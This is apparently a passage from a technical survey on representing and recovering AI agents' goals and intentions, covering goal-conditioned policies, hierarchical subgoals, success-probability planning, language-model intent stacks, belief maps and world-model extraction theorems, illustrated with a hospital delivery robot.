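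The theory does not explain where an agent's first goal comes from. As Amir and colleagues observe, an agent cannot choose its goals by their value if its goals determine what it values. They propose that an agent should favour goals whose telic states it can control. In the opening of a chess game, for instance, checkmate is too remote to guide a player's moves, so she does better to aim at developing her pieces. But complete indifference satisfies this criterion perfectly, because an agent that regards all experiences as equally good has only one telic state and is always in it. Amir and colleagues recommend controllable goals only "all else being equal", so some other consideration is needed to rule out indifference.

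Their algorithm also starts from a goal that someone supplies and then revises it. After the revision, the delivery robot might prefer 65% success to 53%, though the hospital had no such preference. Someone who read only the revised ordering could not tell whether the robot wanted 65% success for its own sake or as a step towards 75%.

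## Goal-conditioned policies and hierarchies of subgoals

Engineers can separate an agent's final goal from the steps towards it by storing them in different places. In a hierarchy, a higher-level policy receives the final goal and chooses a subgoal, and a lower-level policy acts to reach that subgoal. If the delivery robot worked like this, someone inspecting it halfway through a run might find "bring the medicine to the patient" at the higher level and "go to the pharmacy" at the lower level. The lower-level policy must be able to pursue many different goals.

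### Giving a policy its goal

A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal g as an additional input, so the probability of choosing an action becomes π(a | s, g). Its value function V(s, g) also depends on the goal, because a doorway can be close to one destination and far from another. Kaelbling studied such agents in 1993. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues trained a single network to estimate V(s, g) for any combination of state and goal, and called it a universal value function approximator. They hoped it would also give sensible estimates for goals not used in training.

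Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, describe the usual reward, which is 0 when the agent reaches the goal and −1 at every step before that. Maximising this reward means arriving in as few steps as possible. In a world without chance, an agent that needs d more steps has the value

V(s, g) = −(1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ)

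With γ = 0.9, a goal one step away has a value of −1, and a goal two steps away has a value of −1.9.

An untrained agent rarely reaches its assigned goal, so it would learn little from these rewards alone. Researchers address this with *hindsight relabelling*. If the robot sets out for the left room and ends up at the linen cupboard, the training program also stores the run as a successful trip to the cupboard. The robot did not go there on purpose, but it can still learn from the run how to get there.

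A goal input makes some tests of intention easier. We can change the goal from "patient's room" to "empty room", without changing the sensor, and see whether the robot starts going against the sensor. But the name we give an input does not determine how the network uses it. The best response to "patient's room" is to follow the sensor, which a network could learn to do without learning anything about patients. The goal is also usually a single state to reach, so it cannot express many of the tasks that richer goal languages can.

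### From feudal managers to learned subgoals

Dayan and Hinton's feudal reinforcement learning (1992) arranged learners as managers and workers. A manager set its worker a task and rewarded the worker for completing it, even if this did not help the manager with its own task. The worker therefore needed no information about the task's purpose. In 1999, Sutton, Precup and Singh gave the lower level a more general form, the option. A higher-level policy chooses an option, follows it until its stopping condition is met, and then chooses another.

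Later systems learned the subgoals too. In FeUdal Networks (Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2017), a subgoal was a direction in a space of learned features and had no evident meaning to a person. Director (Hafner and colleagues, 2022) also chose subgoals in a learned space, but this space was part of a model the agent used to predict its observations. The same model could turn a subgoal into an image, so researchers could see the situation the lower level was trying to bring about.

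HIQL (Park and colleagues, 2023) learns both levels from a fixed collection of recorded runs. The higher level proposes a state to reach k steps from now. Training favours proposals with a large advantage, V(s_{t+k}, g) − V(s_t, g), which measures how much closer the proposed state is to the final goal. If the robot is ten steps from the goal and there is no discounting, a subgoal six steps from the goal has an advantage of 4, while one in a dead end twelve steps away has an advantage of −2. Training also favours lower-level actions that bring the robot closer to the subgoal, measured in the same way.

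A proposed state would be fairly easy to read, but in practice HIQL compresses it into a short learned code before passing it to the lower level.

### What a subgoal code leaves out

In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that such a code can lose information that the lower level needs. HIQL learns its code while learning to estimate values, so training preserves whatever helps to predict value. Suppose the delivery robot stands in a corridor with one room a step to its left and another a step to its right. Both rooms have a value of −1, so a code that contains only the distance predicts the value perfectly. But this code is the same for both rooms, and the robot must go left to reach one and right to reach the other. A code that contains the signed difference in position, −1 or +1, distinguishes the two rooms.

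Hyeon and colleagues call a code Z *action-sufficient* if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

This means the full goal G gives no further information about the best action A once we know the state S and the code Z. If the quantity is above zero, no lower-level policy that sees only S and Z can fully match the optimal policy, however much data it learns from.

In a test on simulated tasks with cubes, two lower-level policies received perfect subgoals from an optimal run. The policy that used value-based codes succeeded much less often than the one that learned its code together with its actions. The value estimates rose reliably on the way to the goal, so poor estimates did not explain the difference.

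Action-sufficient codes are better for choosing actions but not necessarily easier to interpret. The best next action, for example, would itself be an action-sufficient code. Someone who found "move left" in the robot's memory would know what it was about to do, but not where it was going.

*Dual Goal Representations* (2025) instead represents a goal by how long it takes to reach from other states, and reports consistent improvements in simulated locomotion and manipulation. Sakib and colleagues tested whether the accuracy of these temporal distances mattered. In deterministic mazes, they replaced the learned estimates with the exact distances to each goal from up to 256 landmarks. There was no statistically distinguishable difference in success in six of nine comparisons, while the exact distances did better in two and the learned ones in one.

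They also added errors to the exact distances. With the largest errors, the rank correlation between the encoded and true distances of faraway goals fell from 1.00 to −0.41. Success fell by 6.4 percentage points with one learning algorithm and 5.1 with the other, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. Success was about as high even with codes that contained no distance information. The errors stayed the same throughout training, so each goal kept its own code, and the policies may have used the codes mainly as labels to tell goals apart. If so, decoding the distances would show an investigator how the code was structured but not how the policy used it.

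Changing how the agent represented its own position had a much larger effect. When Sakib and colleagues added fixed sine and cosine functions of the agent's coordinates to its input, success in a large maze rose from 32% to 84%. So an agent may fail even with a perfectly accurate goal, because its policy barely distinguishes one location from another. These results come from simulated navigation with two to eight training runs per condition and may not carry over to agents that see only images or part of the state.

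Goals can also be written as text. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use language models to describe the goal and the current situation as lists of objects and attributes, such as a mug whose location is "on the table". Because the agent sees only part of its surroundings, the program updates its description of the current situation after each observation, then computes a reward from the similarity of the two lists. Agents that planned with these rewards had success rates 21.64% higher on household tasks and 12.40% higher on science experiments than agents that reacted without planning.

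A person can read such a goal without training a probe to decode it. However, the program also rewrites the goal list during the task, because a vague instruction may become more specific once the agent has seen the room. A reader would have to check that the latest list still describes what the user asked for.

### Planning with probabilities of success

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) want every part of a plan to predict events that a person can name, so *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* replaces the reward function with two other functions. The *goal function* f_g(x, a) is the probability that action a achieves the goal in state x. The *constraint function* f_c(x, a) is the probability that the action does not violate a constraint. For example, f_c would be 0 on a staircase that a robot must never enter and 1 on ordinary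 floor.

At each step, the agent achieves the goal without a violation with probability f₁ = f_g f_c. With probability f₂ = (1 − f_g) f_c, it neither achieves the goal nor violates a constraint, and so can continue. The highest possible probability of success is then

κ(x) = max_a [ f₁(x, a) + f₂(x, a) Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states x′. The equation resembles the one for an optimal value function, but κ is always a probability. If several actions give the same probability of success, the agent takes the one with the shortest expected time to success.

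A second recursion keeps a record of where and when success occurs. Let η⁺(x_f, t | x) be the probability that an agent starting in x first achieves the goal in state x_f after t steps. If a is the action that the policy chooses in x, then

η⁺(x_f, t | x) = f₂(x, a) Σ P(x′ | x, a) η⁺(x_f, t − 1 | x′)

To succeed in t steps, the agent must get through the present step and then succeed in t − 1 steps from wherever it lands. For t = 0, the probability is f₁(x, a) if x_f is the present state and 0 otherwise. A matching record, η⁻, gives where and when the agent fails, either by violating a constraint or by reaching a state from which success is impossible. The entries in η⁺ sum to κ, and those in η⁻ sum to 1 − κ.

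Each policy becomes an option that ends when the agent succeeds, violates a constraint or can no longer succeed. The combined record acts like a transition function for the whole option, because it gives the probabilities of where and when the option will end.

### Longer plans and more variables

Planners can use these records to predict what will happen if the agent follows one option after another. If η₁ and η₂ are the records for two options, the record for both in sequence is

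η₁₂(x₂, t | x) = Σ Σ η₂(x₂, t − t₁ | x₁) η₁(x₁, t₁ | x)

The sums run over all the places x₁ and times t₁ at which the first option may end. For example, suppose the delivery robot must first collect the medicine. It reaches the pharmacy after three steps with probability 0.5 or after five steps with probability 0.4, and otherwise gets stuck. From the pharmacy, it reaches the ward in four steps with probability 0.8. It therefore completes the journey in seven steps with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and in nine steps with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, for a total probability of 0.72.

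The times matter because other things change while the robot is moving. If its battery lasts only eight steps, its chance of completing the journey falls from 0.72 to 0.4. We could not have calculated the 0.4 from the total of 0.72 alone.

Including the battery in the state would make the planning problem much larger. With 100 locations, 50 battery levels and 8 stages of the task, the robot would have 40,000 states. Ringstrom and Schrater avoid solving the full problem by separating the location x from the other variables z:

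η(z_f, x_f, t | z, x) = η(x_f, t | x) Π ρ_k(z_f,k | z_k, t)

Here ρ_k predicts the value of the k-th other variable after t steps, and the product runs over all these variables. The planner can solve the movement problem once, find how long the journey may take, and work out how much charge will be left.

This works only if the other variables change in the same way everywhere on the robot's route. Ringstrom and Schrater therefore treat any place that would change them differently as a constraint. On the way to the pharmacy, for instance, the robot would have to avoid the charging point, and charging would be a separate option. The simple formula also assumes that nothing decisive happens to the other variables on the way, such as the battery running out. A more general version allows for such events.

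The planner then searches through sequences of options. In one demonstration, a simulated honey badger has to take honey and flowers to a friend on the other side of a locked mountain pass, drinking often enough to stay alive. A sleeping bear guards the key, and the smell of the honey or flowers would wake it, so the badger must fetch the key first. Each movement goes in the intended direction 95% of the time. The best plan succeeds with probability 0.3 and violates a constraint with probability 0.7. The record shows these probabilities and where the plan is likely to fail.

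The number of sequences grows very fast. In another example, an agent must repeat a three-part job ten times to earn a $10 entrance fee. A planner that searches through the parts separately has 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, sequences to consider. If it treats the whole job as a fourth option, it needs sequences of only ten options, and there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, of those. Ringstrom and Schrater warn that a planner relying only on such combined options may miss the solution to other problems.

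### The delivery robot without rewards

We can apply the recursion to the original delivery robot by treating its beliefs as states. There are no constraints, so f_c is 1 everywhere. Looking never achieves the goal directly, while entering a room achieves it with the probability that the patient is there. If the robot enters the wrong room, the episode ends and κ is 0.

| Belief that the patient is on the left | Best action | Success at this step | Success later | κ |
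|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, before looking | look | 0 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8, after a left reading | enter left | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.2, after a right reading | enter right | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The record is more detailed. The robot has a 0.4 chance of succeeding after a left reading, a 0.4 chance of succeeding after a right reading, and a 0.2 chance of ending in the empty room. We can calculate the value of 4 from these probabilities and the original rewards, but not the other way around, because following a nurse who is right 70% of the time also has a value of 4.

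The two approaches can also lead to different actions. Suppose a nurse has told the robot that the patient is on the left with probability 0.75. Going straight in has an expected reward of 5, which is more than looking first, so a robot that maximises reward goes in without looking. A robot that maximises its probability of success looks first, because following the sensor raises that probability from 0.75 to 0.8. The reward of −2 determined how much chance of success to give up to save battery charge, and the goal function omits this trade-off.

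### Whether rewards make agents harder to interpret

Ringstrom and Schrater argue that reward maximisation conflicts with interpretability because it combines rewards and costs into an expected total, and you can't tell from the total which events contributed to it. This is a fair criticism of value functions, as the robot's value of 4 illustrates. But an agent that maximises reward can also store predictions of events.

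Ringstrom and Schrater explain how to make such predictions themselves. Take a policy trained on reward, and divide the states into terminal states T, where the agent receives a reward or penalty, and the remaining states N. Let P_NN contain the policy's transition probabilities between non-terminal states and P_NT its probabilities of moving from these to terminal states. The probability of first reaching terminal state j from state i after t steps is then

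(P_NN^(t−1) P_NT)(i, j)

They call the result a "makeshift" record. They mainly object to the extra work, because the planner must first find the policy and then calculate its consequences, after which the value function is no longer useful. The record also doesn't add up to 1 if the agent might wander forever. These objections are reasons to prefer their method for planning, but they don't show that reward maximisation prevents interpretation. For the delivery robot, the policies and predictions are the same.

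Related methods are much older. *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models* (2012) gives an optimality equation for the probabilities of states in an ordinary MDP, and uses it to build predictive models of options that a planner can combine into models of further options. Ringstrom and Schrater place their work in this tradition. They criticise the successor representation, another predictive method, which stores how often an agent can expect to visit each state and gives less weight to later visits. They argue that it does not separate where the agent will be from when it will be there, so its predictions cannot be chained together as option models can.

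Their argument is stronger for problems with many variables. They know of no way to add up the value functions of separate options to get the correct value of a whole plan, except where the values are path lengths or costs. So this kind of planning may require predicting events, whether or not someone also attaches rewards to them.

The intentions of an agent that plans this way would be unusually easy to identify. The goal function specifies the aim, the chosen options are the means, and side effects such as a falling battery level appear in the predictions but not in the goal. An investigator could therefore separate aims from side effects, provided that the agent really used these functions to choose its actions. However, somebody still has to supply the goal function. Ringstrom and Schrater suggest that agents could choose goals by their effect on *empowerment*, which measures how many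 different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. A key is valuable by this standard because it gives access to more places. But the standard favours goals that leave the agent with more choices, and a delivery robot might gain more of them by keeping a master key than by helping a patient.

The equations also require a known, discrete model in which the agent sees the full state. The delivery robot's beliefs could serve as states because it looks only once and so has very few. If it took many readings, the number of possible beliefs could become unmanageable. A wrong model also produces a wrong record, as it would for the robot that trusts its rewired sensor.

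Ringstrom and Schrater also acknowledge that their agents may be too cautious under uncertainty. Since time only breaks ties, a robot might take a very long detour to reduce a tiny risk of collision. They acknowledge too that the search can take exponentially long, and that they have no method for finding the best plan when outcomes depend on chance and the plan must respond to what happens between options. If "look", "enter left" and "enter right" were three separate options, the best fixed sequence would succeed only half the time, because the robot would have to choose a room before seeing the sensor reading. The robot could do better by planning again after looking, or by treating "look and follow the sensor" as a single option.

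### Options as commitments

A hierarchy seems to come closer than a simple policy to meeting Bratman's conditions for an intention. The agent stores its choice of option until the option ends, and that choice affects every action in the meantime. This gives the agent a kind of persistence that a policy without memory lacks. The lower level also works out the means by selecting the movements that will take the robot to the pharmacy.

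Ringstrom and Schrater's stopping rule closely resembles Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, because the agent does not give up an option when something better comes along. A robot following the option "go to the left room" would keep going even after a second reading cancelled the first, while one following "reach the patient" could turn round. A designer who divides a task into very narrow options therefore risks making the agent persist with steps that no longer help with the task.

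An agent may persist with a subgoal without having a reason to. Director chooses a new subgoal after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the lower level has reached the old one. It may therefore drop a subgoal that it has nearly reached, or pursue a useless one until the steps run out. A person who changed her plans on a fixed schedule would hardly count as reconsidering them for good reasons.

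Sutton, Precup and Singh proposed a better rule, under which the agent interrupts an option whenever choosing again has a higher value than continuing. They proved that, with correct values, this never makes the agent's policy worse. But the agent must compare the alternatives at every step, which removes much of what Bratman meant by settling a matter. Keeping to an option would then be worthwhile mainly when the comparison takes a lot of computation or the agent's estimates are unreliable.

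Excluding incompatible plans is harder. Because only one option is active at a time, the robot cannot try to go left and right at once, but a higher-level policy can still select "go left", then "go right", then "go left" again, without detecting that these aims conflict. Bratman's agent would rule out one of the two because they do not fit into a single plan.

Ringstrom and Schrater's planner does more, because it searches for whole sequences that can succeed. It rejects a plan in which the badger picks up the honey before the key, since the later step would then be impossible. It can reject some sequences without considering movement, because if no order of tasks would work even for an agent able to perform any task at will, no route will work either. This is close to the consistency that Bratman requires. However, the planner checks for it while still choosing a plan. It needs a further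 rule to treat the chosen plan as settled and test new opportunities against it, as the filter does in a BDI program.

In the feudal arrangement, it is also unclear whose intention a subgoal is. If the manager sends the worker to fetch a key, the key is a means for the manager, but the worker earns its reward whether or not there is a door to open. Asking whether the system would still fetch a key if it already had one could therefore give different answers at the two levels, since the manager might choose something else while a worker with the same instruction would continue. To explain the robot's behaviour, it seems best to ask about both levels together, because neither would have fetched the key alone.

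### A written stack of intentions

An agent built on a language model can store its intentions as ordinary sentences. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hippocam, an agent built around the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each of its "intents" consists of a purpose, conditions for ending it, and the number of the message at which work on it began. The intents form a stack, with the broadest purpose at the bottom and the most immediate at the top. Before each step, a second model reads the conversation and the stack, opens or closes intents, and writes guidance for the main model.

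The second model's instructions distinguish a purpose from the actions that serve it. When the main model reads another source, its intent to research a topic stays open, but when it starts writing the report, a new intent is needed. Every intent needs a definite condition for success and another for failure. A setback meets neither, so the original intent stays open, and the second model can open another for recovering from the setback. The second model needs evidence that the work is finished or can't be done before it closes an intent. A statement by the main model that it is *about* to finish isn't enough. The second model must close narrower intents before the broader ones that contain them.

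Suppose the delivery robot used this system and could continue after entering the wrong room. The goal "Bring the medicine to the patient" would stay open, and the subgoal "try the other room" would open above it in the stack. This written record would be evidence that the robot had not meant to end up in the empty room, which the intention quotient obscured on its unlucky run.

The stack meets several of Bratman's conditions better than an option does. Purposes persist through failed attempts, and each new intent comes with a reason for pursuing it now. The second model is not allowed to write a full plan in advance, so the agent fills in details as it goes, as Bratman's partial plans allow.

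The stack does less to exclude incompatible plans. It cannot hold two purposes side by side, so when a task has independent parts, the second model must write one broader intent or open only the first part. This stops the parts from competing for the next step. But someone who intends to post a letter and cook dinner also needs to notice if the post office will close before dinner is ready. The instructions include no check for such conflicts, and a purpose cannot rule out other plans before it is on the stack.

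Reconsideration is also limited. The success condition covers a purpose the agent has achieved, and the failure condition covers one it can no longer pursue. A purpose that has become pointless but is still achievable meets neither, unless the second model included that case in the exit conditions. If a nurse has already given the patient the medicine, the robot should give up the delivery even if it could still make it. Cohen and Levesque's relativised goals allow for this by linking a goal to the reason for having it. Hippocam records a reason for each intent, but its instructions don't require the second model to close the intent when that reason no longer applies.

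The stack partly describes what the main model intends and partly prescribes what it should do, because the second model infers the current purpose from the conversation and then gives the main model its next goal. Reading the stack would be like reading the intentions in a BDI program only if the main model's actions depended on the stack.

The published experiments give limited evidence about this. Hippocam matched or beat six other agents on seven of eight measures, but the results come from single runs, and the agents used different amounts of computing. In a more specific test, Zeng and colleagues stopped the intents from guiding what the agent kept when it condensed its memories. Its score on a set of interleaved tasks fell from 88.7% to 65.6%, and the share of irrelevant filler it kept rose from 14% to 63%. The drop in score was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and they note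 that part of it came from how the benchmark graded answers.

That experiment tests how intents affect memory. The second model opened and closed intents and guided the main model in both conditions, so the comparison does not isolate how intents affect the main model's choice of actions. A more direct test would change one purpose in the stack, for example from "bring the medicine to the patient" to "return the medicine to the pharmacy", give the main model the corresponding guidance, and check whether the agent turns round.

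## What can be recovered from a trained policy about its intended outcomes

Most trained agents store no explicit record of their purposes. An agent trained by Q-learning stores only action values, Q(s, a), which estimate future reward. After an accident, an investigator may want to know which events the agent expected its action to lead to. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues that the investigator cannot in general work this out from the action values.

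### Two hospitals with the same values

Suppose the delivery robot might have trained in either of two hospitals. In hospital A, its sensor is right 80% of the time and every door opens. In hospital B, the sensor is always right, but doors jam 40% of the time, and a jammed door ends the episode with no further reward. The other rewards are the same as before.

| Action | Value in hospital A | Value in hospital B |
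|---|---|---|
| follow the sensor after a reading | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| go against the sensor after a reading | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 | 0.6 × (−10) = −6 |
| enter without looking | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 | 0.6 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10) = 0 |
| look, then follow the sensor | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 2 = 4 |

Fully trained robots from the two hospitals would store identical values. But a robot from hospital A should expect to end up in the empty room one time in five, while one from hospital B should expect never to end up there and to get stuck two times in five. If we found a robot in the empty room and knew only its stored values, we could not tell whether its training had given it any reason to expect to end up there.

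Yau and colleagues base their proof on a single environment. The agent first goes up or down, and either branch can end in a reward of 2. Both opening moves therefore have a value of 2, and the value of the starting state does not reveal which path the agent expects to take. They conclude that no one can produce this kind of explanation afterwards in any MDP with several optimal policies. One example does not fully establish a claim about all such MDPs, and someone with a map of the branches and all the action values could trace the best path from either opening move.

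An investigator who knew which hospital the robot was in could calculate what was likely to happen, but the robot may have learned to expect something different. Yau and colleagues give several reasons for this, including differences between training and later use, biases in the learning method, and training on atypical stored experiences.

### A record of expected outcomes

Their remedy is to learn a second table, the *belief map* H, during training. For each action, H(s, a) contains the number of times the agent can expect to visit every combination of state and action from then on, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning updates a value, it also updates the map:

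H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of the update, 1(s, a) counts the visit just made, and a′ is the action with the highest value in the new state s′. The map has no effect on what the agent learns to do.

A belief map is *consistent* with the action values if multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives the value of the action:

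Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, u] R(x, u)

The sum runs over all states x and actions u. Yau and colleagues prove that the equation holds after every update if both tables start at zero. It holds at the start because both sides are 0. Each update then gives old estimates and new experience the same weights in both tables, and uses the same next action, so the two sides stay equal. The map therefore matches the agent's values even halfway through training, when both may be wrong.

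The proof requires each reward to depend only on the current state and action, so we can treat the ways an episode may end as extra states. The robot's belief maps for looking are then:

| Expected visits | Hospital A | Hospital B | Reward per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| looking | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| patient's room | 0.8 | 0.6 | +10 |
| empty room | 0.2 | 0 | −10 |
| jammed door | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Value of looking** | **4** | **4** | |

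The maps distinguish the hospitals, but a map can be consistent with the values and still be wrong. If we swapped the maps, each would still add up to 4. We can trust a map because it was learned from the same experiences as the values.

This is a problem for deep Q-learning, which replaces the tables with neural networks. The networks start with random weights, so the proof fails at its first step, and a map could be wrong even if its total were right. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that their method might then attribute the wrong intention to an agent and lead people to assign blame wrongly.

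Their most informative demonstration compares two blackjack agents, one trained well and the other trained on a small, fixed collection of recorded games. The second agent's map showed that it greatly overestimated its chance of going bust if it took another card, which explained why it stopped too early. Simulating its future play would not have revealed this mistaken expectation, because a simulation shows only what is actually likely to happen.

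In another task, the agent balanced a pole on a cart but received only a coarse description of their positions and speeds. The physics was deterministic, so a simulation from one starting point always produced the same path, but the belief map covered many more states because situations that looked alike to the agent could develop differently. In a third task, a taxi's map at first showed several possible routes, which narrowed to one as the taxi approached its destination. Comparing the maps for the best and second-best actions showed how the expected outcome would change if the taxi chose differently. At one point, the second-best action would have left the taxi where it was.

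These tasks are small enough to draw on a page, and Yau and colleagues accept that their method suits such problems best. They suggest that larger agents could record concepts instead of states, such as whether a chess piece is pinned.

A belief map, which has been described as revealing an agent's intention, contains everything the agent expects, including side effects. The delivery robot's map includes its battery use and its occasional visits to the empty room. The map would still help an investigator after someone rewired the sensor. It would continue to show an 80% chance of the robot finding the patient, which is evidence that the robot's wrong turns were mistakes.

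### What counts as a competent agent

A belief map is available only if someone decided to keep one before training began. Without one, an investigator may still learn a great deal from an agent that can pursue many goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), earlier titled *General agents need world models*, proves that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent determines an approximate model of its environment, and explains how to extract that model by giving the agent goals and observing its choices.

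The theorem concerns a goal-conditioned policy in an environment with finitely many states. The agent sees the full state, can get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action in one of them, now, at the next step or eventually. A *compound* goal consists of several sequences of simple goals joined by "or", and its depth is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

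An agent is competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if for every goal of that depth or less

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

If δ is 0.25 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, a competent agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. This definition of competence makes no assumptions about how the agent chooses its actions or whether its preferences are rational. Investigators can, in principle, test whether an agent meets it.

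### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose we want to find out how often the doors in hospital B open, using only the policy of a robot that can try a door repeatedly. We give the robot a compound goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn left first, then try the door ten times and have it open *at most* k times
- turn right first, then try the door ten times and have it open *more than* k times

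The first turn has no effect on the door and only shows which outcome the robot is betting on. When k is 0, the robot should turn right, because the door will almost certainly open at least once. We then repeat the test with larger k until the robot turns left.

If the door opens 60% of the time, the chance of more than five openings is 0.63 and the chance of more than six is 0.38. An optimal robot therefore changes its bet when k reaches 6. This switch point, k*, is the median number of openings. The extraction procedure estimates the probability as (k* − ½) divided by the number of attempts, which is 0.55 here.

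A less competent robot may switch at a different point. If δ is 0.5, it can choose a bet whose chance of success is only half that of the better one, so it might switch at 5, 6 or 7, giving an estimate between 0.45 and 0.65. More attempts give a more precise estimate. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible result produces a complete model of the environment.

For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy determines an estimate with

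|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Ten attempts require a goal of depth 21, made up of the first turn and two simple goals per attempt. With P at 0.6 and δ at 0.5, the error is at most 0.22 at this depth and 0.07 at depth 201. For any δ below 1, the bound approaches zero as the depth increases. An agent that often fails at very long tasks must therefore still contain an accurate model, as long as it does not fail too much more often than the best possible agent.

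The guarantee is weaker for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability, even if δ is 0. An agent could therefore meet the standard without having learned that a one-in-a-thousand accident was possible. Accident investigators will often be interested in such events.

### Testing the extraction procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every group of agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error still fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts for competent agents.

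| Deepest goals used | Average error, agents with 500 steps | Average error, agents with 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals hardly helped with the least experienced agents, presumably because those agents had learned an inaccurate picture of the environment. All the agents planned with an explicit model built from their experience, which the extraction procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore supports the procedure but does not test whether agents trained by model-free methods also acquire a model.

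### Why short-sighted agents escape

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. A robot that wants to get through one of two doors at its next step needs to know which door is more likely to open, but not how likely either is to open. If it chooses the left door, the left and right doors could have a 90% and 80% chance of opening, or 9% and 8%.

Richens and colleagues prove that no other procedure could do better with such agents. They imagine an environment in which every action has the same effect. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so even a complete list of the agent's choices places no limit on any single probability. With longer goals, the agent has to compare numbers of successes, which depend on how large the probability is.

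The procedure can't be applied to the original delivery robot either, but for a different reason. Although the robot plans two steps ahead, it has only one goal, so we cannot offer it the bets that the procedure needs.

### Weaker requirements

Few real agents are equally good at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic policies that respond only to the current state and the goal. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, a non-optimal policy of this kind will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, such as what happens when it tries to log in to a website. A model recovered from the agent's behaviour may be wrong about any transition that has not passed the test. Their algorithm also needs the true probability of each transition as an input, so it can be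 used to check what an agent knows but not to learn anything new about the environment.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that much simpler compound goals are enough. The original bets combine many sequences, because the door could open six times out of ten in 210 different orders. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as "the door opens r times in a row, or it fails to open s times in a row". The two sequences have probabilities P^r and (1 − P)^s. If P is 0.6, the best possible robot bets on 17 openings in a row rather than 10 failures in a row, but on 10 failures rather than 18 openings. These two choices imply that P lies between 0.591 and 0.601.

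For deterministic policies with a failure rate below one half, the error of this method shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the general bound of Richens and colleagues. However, the method requires the agent to choose well between very unlikely outcomes, such as 17 openings in a row (a chance of about 1 in 6,000) and 10 failures (about 1 in 9,500). An agent could be competent at every task people give it and still choose badly between these two.

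Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. Such an agent could turn left or right with equal probability whatever k was. It would pick the better bet half the time, so it would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. The theorem therefore requires a failure rate below one half, which forces the agent to favour the better bet whenever the difference between the two is large enough. We can then look for the value of k at which the robot's more likely turn changes from right to left. The error is larger than for deterministic agents and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

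### When the agent cannot see the state

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it sees only part of its surroundings. Cifuentes proves that the result for random policies still holds in this case, provided the goals refer to the hidden states. This is surprising, because the agent might receive the same observation everywhere and never know where it was.

Because the goals have no time limit, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right place and take the right action as many times as needed. After the first turn, the agent cannot do better than moving at random, so only the first turn requires any knowledge of the environment. The agent may even achieve its goal without knowing that it has.

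Cifuentes expects the result to depend on these assumptions. If the agent loses something by taking longer, random movement may no longer be optimal and the theorem may fail. If the goals refer to observations and every state looks the same, the best policy does not depend on the transition probabilities, so we cannot recover them from it.

The theorem also recovers only the transition probabilities, not the observation function. For the delivery robot, we could use it to learn how often doors jam, but not how reliable the robot takes its sensor to be, which we needed to know to decide whether it wanted the patient's room or the empty one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) deals more directly with beliefs. It shows that agents need memory resembling a belief state if they do well on average at predicting the results of their actions under partial observation.

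### Why the results are compatible

Yau and colleagues showed that different futures can produce the same action values, while Richens and colleagues recovered a model of the future from a policy. These results are compatible because the action values Yau and colleagues studied concern one reward, whereas the policy Richens and colleagues used is goal-conditioned and can be queried about many goals.

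Suppose the robot in each hospital also learns values for a second goal, with a reward of 1 for ending at a jammed door and 0 for everything else. Following the sensor has a value of 0 for this goal in hospital A and 0.4 in hospital B, so the chances of ending in the two rooms add up to 1 in A and 0.6 in B. The original value of 6 implies that, in both hospitals, the chance of ending in the patient's room is 0.6 higher than the chance of ending in the empty one. The chances are therefore 0.8 and 0.2 in hospital A, and 0.6 and 0 in hospital B.

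*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general method called P-learning. While Q-learning adjusts values until they fit the environment, P-learning starts from an agent's values, policies and reward functions and adjusts a model of the environment until it fits them. If there are too few goals, many models fit, and the result depends partly on the initial guess.

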